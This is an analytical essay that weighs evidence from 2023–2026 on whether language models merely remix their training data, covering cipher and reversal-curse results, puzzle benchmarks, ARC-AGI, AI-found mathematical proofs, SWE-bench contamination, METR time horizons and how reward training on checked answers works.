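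Results from 2025 suggest slow improvement. Atbash, a cipher that reverses the alphabet, has a rule as simple as the Caesar cipher's but is much rarer in text. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that the reasoning model o4-mini decoded Atbash much better than GPT-4o, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, did better than both. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that automatically written instructions helped older models most on rare Caesar shifts, perhaps by prompting them to wrap around at the end of the alphabet. If so, the models had some ability that they weren't using without the instructions.

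Recent models have also been tested on counting letters, a related weakness. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) gave six models five counting questions, 100 times each. They were right 80.3% of the time with reasoning switched off and 99.3% with it set high. GPT-5.4 got one question wrong all 100 times without reasoning and right all 100 times with it. Two Claude models made no mistakes in either setting. The study didn't vary how common the correct number was, so it can't show whether the remaining errors tend towards familiar answers. But with so few errors left, any such tendency could have little effect on short tasks like this.

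### Facts learned in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The models could then complete that sentence but failed when asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies". They gave the right name no more probability than a random one. The problem was milder with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

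This failure follows almost directly from how training works. Training on "A is B" adjusts the probability of B after A, but not the probability of A after B. The problem is in how models store facts, because a model can easily reverse "A is B" when the statement is in its prompt. People also struggle to recite the alphabet backwards, but few who learned who composed a piece would be unable to connect the composer with the piece.

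In 2025, Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the effect again when they trained a Gemini model on new facts. They could reduce it by having a model write out what follows from those facts and adding the results to the training data. Reasoning before answering helps less here than with ciphers, because a model can't reason from a fact it fails to recall, though it may be able to guess candidates and check each in the direction it learned. Models in 2026 are therefore likely to have some of the same trouble with obscure facts that their training text mentions in only one direction. The original celebrity questions are no longer a good test of this, because people have discussed the best-known examples online in both directions.

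### Puzzles that need thousands of moves

Shojaee and colleagues, also at Apple, chose four puzzles whose difficulty they could increase without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its non-reasoning model V3, using 25 attempts at each puzzle size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

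On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better at medium difficulty. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write shorter reasoning traces, leaving most of their token allowance unused. Giving them the solution method didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalise.

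*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, raised two main objections. The first was that some solutions were too long for the models to write out. At about ten tokens a move, a complete solution takes some 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and some 82,000 for 13, and the 13-disk solution exceeds the limit. When asked for a short program that prints the solution, several models produced a correct one for 15 disks. The second objection was that Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for failing to solve river-crossing puzzles that have no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people have to cross in a boat under rules about who may be left with whom, which is impossible with six or more pairs and three seats.

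The point about the boat is decisive for those puzzles. The point about length explains less than it seems to, because Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine disks, well within the limit. He argues that they stopped early because the list was getting long, and he quotes a model that stopped for that reason. But he ran few trials of his own, and a model could write the Tower of Hanoi program from memory, since it is a standard exercise in programming courses.

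Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tried to settle the matter in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When they used only solvable river crossings, models solved some with more than 100 pairs. With the Tower of Hanoi, models still went wrong at around eight disks, even when the researchers let them proceed a few moves at a time. The collapse was therefore partly real, though unsolvable crossings in the earlier test had exaggerated it.

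The real part of the weakness persists in newer systems. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tested how well models track an exact state through a long series of changes. Accuracy fell to half at 22 steps for GPT-4o, 27 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 29 for DeepSeek-R1, a narrow range for three quite different models. On series of more than 20 steps, Opus 4.5 scored between 35% and 41% under three conditions and 94% under another, and the paper argues that models should hand such work to tools. People also make mistakes in long mechanical procedures and use paper or computers to carry them out. The result is evidence against reliable exact computation inside the model, but weaker evidence about whether a model understands the procedure, which the parrot view denies.

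### Asking for a cleverer character

The persona view can be tested by describing a cleverer character in the prompt. If the model answers as the character described, its answers should improve. A prompt describing a careful "Professor Smith" had already raised scores on questions about popular misconceptions, and janus had expected more discoveries of this kind.

Early results from role-play prompting looked good. In *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, Kong and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT play roles such as an excellent mathematics teacher. Accuracy rose from 53.5% to 63.8% on a set of algebra questions, and from 23.8% to 84.2% on a task that required joining the last letters of several words. But Kong and colleagues noticed that the role made the model write out its steps, as a teacher would. Much of the gain may therefore have come from writing out the steps.

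Larger tests found little benefit from giving a model a role. Zheng and colleagues tested 162 roles on four families of models with 2,410 factual questions, and reported in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2024) that roles did not improve accuracy over a prompt with no role. Some roles helped on particular questions, but the researchers could not predict which role would help any better than by choosing at random. In *Playing Pretend* (2025), Basil and colleagues gave six more recent models graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law. Telling a model it was an expert in the relevant field made no significant difference for five of the six. Telling it that it was a layperson, a child or a toddler generally made its answers worse.

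Marks and colleagues would expect roughly this result, in which a model can act less able than it is but not more able. Post-training has already selected a knowledgeable Assistant, so the word "toddler" in a prompt adds far more information than "expert", which adds almost none. This explanation is plausible, but it came after most of the results. The forecast people actually drew from the view was that a better character would keep giving better answers, and thousands of prompt-writing guides repeated it. That forecast failed for factual and reasoning questions put to current assistants.

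## Problems that were new to the models

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the many hundreds of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, objected at once. Bloom marks a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. In May 2026, however, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had no published solution.

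A problem can be new to a model in several ways. Someone can write a fresh puzzle in a format the model has seen in training. A mathematician can set a problem and keep the answer private, although the answer might still reach a developer. An open question has no answer to leak, but known methods may be enough to solve it. The parrot view implied that performance would collapse on new problems, and a success is stronger evidence against that forecast when the model had less to copy.

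### Puzzles built to resist recall

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first ARC test in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that connects them and apply it to a new grid. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so memorised answers are little help. ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but made the rules interact. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, in which the player must discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, describes their purpose in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as measuring how far AI remains from being able to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

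| Test | Early result | Later result | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | GPT-3: 0% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 98%, at $0.52 a puzzle (2026) | about 64% on average |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 0% without reasoning, single digits with it | Gemini 3 Deep Think: 84.6%, at $13.62 a puzzle (February 2026) | at least two people solved every puzzle, at about $17 each |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6: 0.50% | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7%, at $26,098 for the set (September 2026) | people can solve every game, at about $13 per game attempted |

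The human average for ARC-AGI-1 comes from *H-ARC*, a 2024 study by LeGris and colleagues, and is for the public evaluation puzzles. Model scores on ARC-AGI-1 barely changed for years, and GPT-4o scored only about 5% in 2024. That December, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% at a cost of about $20 a puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. OpenAI had trained this version on many of the public puzzles, so its training covered the format but not the puzzles in the test.

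Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was faster. ARC Prize's July 2026 page on Claude Opus 5 gives that model a score of 30.16%. Less than two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, a model has to write notes on anything it will need later in the game. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

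Astra's 62.7% is the score to compare with other models' results, because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. News reports instead compared Astra's 99.9%, from a different harness, with the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the Standard harness. The Next Web had also published that comparison, and corrected it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In the Standard harness, Astra still scored about eight times as much as Sol.

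The higher score is still relevant to whether Astra could learn unfamiliar games. The Provider Adapter lets a model keep track of its earlier thinking, much as a human player remembers what they were thinking a few moves ago. Using it, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result in the Standard harness. This suggests that losing track of earlier work had held Astra back more than being unable to figure out the games.

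ARC Prize had also tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they needed. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. Before launch, the foundation had guessed that models that finished a game would still need many more actions than people, which was wrong for Astra. The model's notes included a shorthand it had devised for the games, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of moves.

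These results are hard to reconcile with the view that language models' performance collapses on unfamiliar problems. But the setting was favourable, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and developers could practise on the public ones. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra can learn everything a person can.

### Unpublished mathematics

In July 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems whose answers a program can check. The best model solved about 5%. In June 2026, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* cut the set to 43 problems, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some answers marked wrong before the update may therefore have been correct, and scores on the two versions are not strictly comparable.

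GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September 2026 (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*). QbitAI, a Chinese technology publication, reported that month that Astra had since solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. The rise is too large for errors in the first version to explain most of it. However, OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems and solutions, though Epoch kept some back. That access makes the unpublished problems a weaker test than the word "unpublished" suggests, though it isn't evidence that Astra learned the answers.

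A model can also reach a correct final answer by a bad argument. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, instead asks for full proofs of results that its contributors had proved in their own research but never posted online. In its second round, thirty referees judged the work of four AI systems without knowing its source. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that work on seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

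### Open problems on a fixed budget

Adamczewski and Bloom repeat the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies usually announce the open problems their models solve but not the ones they fail to solve. Nobody can calculate a success rate without the failures, so Bloom chose 68 conjectures from Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, looking for the hardest and most interesting. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It had one attempt at each, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no internet access.

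Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, and it solved three more. The five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing, including failed attempts. Most of the other problems got between two and five attempts, all unsuccessful.

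Success was rare, but the models had to write their proofs in Lean, which made the test harder than only solving the problem. The AI-generated disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in English but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet written in Lean. A model with the right idea could easily run out of money while translating it into Lean.

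The low score was also soon out of date. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by someone, many of them in a single release from OpenAI.

### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI thought its work was worth publishing for about 9% of them.

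*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying many candidates. Trying cases one by one cannot prove a statement about infinitely many of them.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some of which had faulty proofs.

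At the end of November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Mathematicians still had to read most of the rest, which experts quoted there thought could take months or years. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most results to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The writing also makes the papers harder to check. One mathematician told a colleague that he would have put a paper on one of his favourite problems "straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor, as Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) recounts.

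Lean can verify that a proof is valid, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Nobody had confirmed that match for OpenAI's results when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release. As of December 2026, the release contains many machine-checked proofs and a larger number of plausible claims. This is enough to show that success on open problems was no longer limited to one or two lucky cases, but 372 can't yet be taken as the number of problems solved.

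### Three Millennium Prize problems

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the question of whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can break down. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then found that OpenAI's Lean proof did not match its written proof. Hansen still thinks the Lean proof solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs.

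The next claim concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI said in October that its model had proved the theory mathematically sound, which is half of the prize problem. A committee of five physicists that OpenAI had convened accepted the proof on 10 November, though its members said they did not fully understand the 1,147-page written version. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem accepts this kind of existence proof only if it also establishes further properties. If he is right, the proof doesn't settle that half of the problem, even if it is valid.

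The evidence is much better for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after volunteers had compared the theorem with an established formal statement of the hypothesis and run the proof through several independently written checkers. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files that found no errors.

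Few people had expected this. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, and Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis. Any prediction that language models could never contribute to mathematics this difficult was wrong. It is harder to say how much of the proof is Claude's. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which implies that the two had worked together until then.

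### The reply that a stochastic system remixes its data

Bender answers examples of new output by saying that a stochastic system remixes its training data, so we should expect it to produce new text, and such text doesn't contradict her view. The 2021 paper supports her on this, because a stochastic parrot would constantly produce sentences nobody has written before. A critic who offers an original sentence as a refutation has misread the paper.

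The difficulty is to find a result that the reply would exclude. A language model assigns a probability to a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

A standard language model gives every token a nonzero probability at every step, so it could in principle produce any text that its tokens can spell, including a correct proof of anything provable. All such texts rearrange pieces that occur in the training data. If "remix" means a rearrangement of word forms, then the term excludes no possible output. It also describes the work of a mathematician who writes a new proof using old words and symbols.

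The model may remix ideas rather than words, and there is some evidence for this. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint (*AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*) that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". People work this way too. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American that "nothing in math is totally without precedent". Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques, and that a small change that everyone had missed may solve even a famous problem.

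Some of the AI solutions also go beyond small changes. Quanta Magazine describes one that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and other important problems were solved with related techniques within days. A definition of "remix" that includes this work would also include some of the best work that mathematicians do.

The word "stochastic" might instead suggest that the models succeed by luck, in which case they shouldn't succeed consistently. In Epoch's extra runs, Astra disproved one Erdős conjecture in all six attempts and proved another in all four. If each attempt had a one-in-ten chance, six successes in a row would happen about once in a million tries. Each attempt involved a lot of trial and error, so the consistency reflects the whole system and not just the model's first guess. The results rule out that kind of luck, but Bender's reply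 doesn't depend on it.

The reply can be tested only if someone says in advance which ideas cannot be reached by remixing. Tao came close to doing so in March 2026, for reasons unrelated to this dispute, when he told an interviewer that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If Alpöge and Claude's proof contains a new type of mathematics, and that part turns out to be Claude's, it would be a serious problem for the claim that models only recombine what they were given. If the proof instead connects known areas, the claim could still be true, but in a sense that would also apply to most human discoveries. The proof is too long and too rough for anyone to tell yet which it does. Rubinstein has begun a guide to the proof, including a survey of the published results it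 uses.

The reply also undermines Bender and Koller's argument that a system without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many responses. If remixing can produce good responses to new questions, such a system does not need to have memorised them.

Bender can still claim that the model does not refer to anything or intend anything by its words. That may be true, but a rival who thinks models learn general procedures would expect the same proofs and game scores. Once Bender's view includes the remix reply, these results cannot distinguish it from the predictor-persona view. They do count against the forecast many people drew from the parrot phrase, that models would fail when the answer was not in their training data.

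### Whether prediction alone would have been enough

The predictor-persona view allowed for results like these but did not predict them. In 2022 janus proposed that a predictor can simulate a character with any goal and any level of skill, up to the limit of the model's own ability. That limit need not match the ability of the people who wrote the training text, so a model could exceed its sources. But janus did not think that better prediction would necessarily make the characters more capable.

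Before November 2026, the training data contained no correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but people had been publishing failed ones for over a century. The most likely continuation of a document titled "A proof of the Riemann hypothesis" was therefore another failed proof. A base model that predicted such documents well would write a convincing but incorrect proof, however much mathematics it had learned.

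The systems that solved open problems relied on much more than prediction. OpenAI credits Astra to advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. In the Erdős test, the model could run code, hand work to copies of itself and keep trying until Lean accepted a proof or the budget ran out. OpenAI's unreleased model spent about 88 hours on Navier–Stokes and another 17 formalising and checking the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Alpöge guided the AI he worked with. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that their work produced over 250,000 pages.

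These results refute the idea that a system that starts by learning from human text can never go beyond what people have done. They are much weaker evidence for janus's claim about prediction, because reward training and search against a checker could each explain much of the success. In a direct test, experimenters would give an open problem to a base model of the same size, with no post-training or proof checker, and vary only the document the model has to continue.

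## Coding agents and the effect of reinforcement learning

A computer can run a program and its tests in seconds, so software is convenient for both evaluating and training models. Developers have used it heavily for both since 2023. Neither the parrot view nor the predictor-persona view was about coding agents that work alone for hours, so the agents' record is mostly evidence about forecasts that other people drew from the two views, and about how far either view still applies.

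### SWE-bench, from 2% to retirement

In 2023 Jimenez, Yang and colleagues released SWE-bench, a test made from real bug reports and feature requests in 12 public Python projects. A model receives a request and the code from before anyone dealt with it, and has to write the change. A scoring program then runs tests that the model wasn't shown. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass on the changed code, while others check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

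The best model in the original study, Claude 2, solved about 2% of the problems, but it had to write its change in one go from a selection of files. In 2024 the same group built SWE-agent, a harness that let a model search the files, edit them and run code. A version of GPT-4 solved 12.5% of the problems with SWE-agent and 1.3% without it. Much of the early improvement therefore came from letting an unchanged model see the results of its own actions.

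By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 of the original problems, was 80.9%. OpenAI had produced this set in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems and remove the unfair ones, but they missed many. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of these had serious faults. One request concerned how a tool displays type hints in Python code. The hidden tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the request never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another case the tests checked three repairs, although the description mentioned only one.

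Faults on that scale affect about 82 of the 500 problems. A model that solved every problem except these would score 83.6%, so the leading models were already close to the highest score anyone could expect from working from the descriptions.

Leaked answers, by contrast, raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning trace referred to a parameter introduced in a later version of the software. The tests required that parameter, but the problem description did not. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's ID, reproduced the description and the human-written fix, including the line numbers. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, and Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

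The reproduced fixes are clear evidence of memorization, which the parrot view gave reason to look for. But memorization can't explain the whole rise from 2%, since GPT-4 had presumably memorized as much without a harness as with one. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, so the scores don't show how much of the last ten points or so came from better programming.

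### Tasks measured by human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its researchers record or estimate how long a skilled person needs for each task, have a model attempt it, and fit a curve to the model's success rate against the human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a skilled person five hours, and the model may finish them much sooner.

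GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had one of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval: about 5 to 66 hours), and METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more that spring. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it was then using. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this was partly because METR had few very long tasks, its staff had often guessed how long people would need for those, and models had come close to completing the whole set.

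The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR (2026) reports that this shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the models were the same.

Even people who followed these measurements closely expected less progress. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave only a 20% chance to more than about 40 hours. By March she thought her forecasts for software had been much too conservative. METR's next report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and used longer, more open-ended tasks. According to an account by The Information, relayed in *AI Can Now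 Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is near the top of Cotra's range, though the tasks were different.

Most people would not call a 50% success rate reliable. METR also calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the 50% and 80% figures from METR's data, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

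| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

These figures can be used to check one forecast that people drew from the parrot view, that agents would fail at long tasks because their errors accumulate. Suppose fatal errors occur at a constant rate. A model with an even chance of finishing a 12-hour task would then have an 80% chance of finishing a task of length

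$$12 \times \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 3.9 \text{ hours}$$

The measured figure for Opus 4.6 is 70 minutes, and the other two models also fall short of what a constant rate would give. The intervals are wide, but this suggests that models fail some fairly short tasks even though they can finish much longer ones. Accumulating errors don't explain that pattern. The forecast was wrong that agents couldn't do long tasks, but closer to right that they would be unreliable at them.

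### Results from ordinary work

Most of METR's tasks require a definite result that a program can score. The technology writer Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this favours tidy problems over the work people do in their jobs. METR's November report partly addressed this objection by asking models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

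OpenAI has published estimates for its own research staff. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the share of tasks that agents finished without human help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing software to run finished models. Even work that looked complete could contain mistakes that took people a long time to correct.

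OpenAI's agents fail at more than half of its tasks of a few hours, while METR estimates a time horizon of about a week for leading models. The two measurements differ in more than how tidy the tasks are, because a researcher may step in to help an agent that would have succeeded alone. Naam is probably right that the longer figure is a poor guide to office work. But success at OpenAI at least doubled in seven months for tasks of both lengths, so progress was rapid, though from a lower starting point. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own tasks and found that none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

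Some agents have taken on whole programs, as in the documented port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Porting a program means rewriting all of it in a new language while keeping its behaviour the same, so it is a far larger task than a single SWE-bench repair. It also suits an agent unusually well, because the old program defines what the new one should do and a computer can compare their behaviour.

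The evidence on whether AI tools make programmers in general more productive is mixed. In 2025 METR ran a randomised experiment with 16 experienced open-source developers, who took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. They believed the tools had made them faster. The tools dated from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current agents. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools had increased coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only about 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

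One reason may be that writing code is only part of producing software. If it makes up a third of the work on a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast while everything else stays the same, the total time falls to

$$\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{2.8} \approx 0.79$$

of what it was, and a team can make about 27% more releases. The third is an assumption, and activity is not the same as speed. Still, the calculation shows that a small rise in releases would be compatible with excellent generated code. It would also be compatible with code that looks good and needs a lot of repair, as someone who holds the parrot view might expect. The study can't distinguish these explanations.

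### How training on checked answers works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards starts with a model that can already write plausible attempts at a task. In a common version, one round of training has these steps:

1. The training program gives the model a task, such as repairing a function so that it passes its tests.
2. The model writes several attempts, say eight. They differ because the software picks tokens partly at random.
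3. The training program runs the tests and gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
4. It subtracts the group's average reward. If two of the eight pass, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25.
5. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable.

For a coding agent, an attempt can be a whole session of reading files, running commands and reacting to error messages, with one reward at the end. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, training makes every token the model wrote in a successful session more probable, including those that contributed nothing to the success.

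If all eight attempts at a task fail, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing from the task. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would produce a success in fewer than 1% of groups of eight. Developers therefore need tasks that the model can already do some of the time, or a way to work up to harder ones.

Pre-training and this kind of training reward different things. Write $P_\theta(y)$ for the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to a text *y*, and *r(y)* for the reward. The two objectives are

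$$\text{pre-training: maximise } \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{people}}[\log P_\theta(y)]$$

$$\text{reward training: maximise } \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta}[r(y)]$$

In pre-training, people wrote the text *y*, and a model does best by giving each text the probability that people actually write it. In reward training, the model writes *y* itself and does best by writing only text that passes the check. Suppose 5% of the solutions people post to a problem are correct. A perfect predictor of those posts would write a correct solution 5% of the time, while a model trained successfully on the reward would write one every time and might use a method no person would have chosen.

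After reinforcement learning, a model still gives each possible next token a probability, so "next-token predictor" accurately describes how it produces text. However, those probabilities no longer estimate what a person would write.

In practice, many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal result for a single task is

$$P_{\text{new}}(y) \propto P_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

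This resembles the formula that Marks and colleagues use for personas, in which training multiplies an existing probability by the weight of new evidence. If a reward of 1 multiplies the odds of an attempt by 1,000, a model that used to succeed 1% of the time will succeed 91% of the time. An attempt that had practically no chance before will remain very unlikely. On this account, reward training selects from what the model could already write. But the formula treats tasks separately, while a network uses the same parameters for all of them, so practice on easier tasks might change what it can do on harder ones.

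### Whether training adds ability

Researchers have tried to separate new ability from greater reliability by giving models many attempts. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Here is an example with two problems and invented numbers.

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
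|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 93% |
| After reward training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made this model four times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but it has narrowed the range of problems the model can solve. Before training, the model could solve both problems given enough attempts, and now it can solve only the first.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on checked answers, using problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions did better with a single attempt at each problem, but as the number of attempts rose into the hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that the reinforcement learning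 they studied had mainly made the models better at finding solutions the base models could already produce. By contrast, training a model on worked solutions from a stronger model did widen the range of problems it could solve.

One objection is that a base model can get a mathematics problem right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if another model also judged its reasoning correct, and found that reward training then kept its advantage at large *k*. But Yue and colleagues had read a sample of the base models' solutions to hard mathematics problems and found valid reasoning in most cases. Luck is also a much weaker explanation for success at programming. A program with only two choices at each of 50 points has more than 10¹⁵ possible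 versions, and a few hundred random attempts would almost never find one that works.

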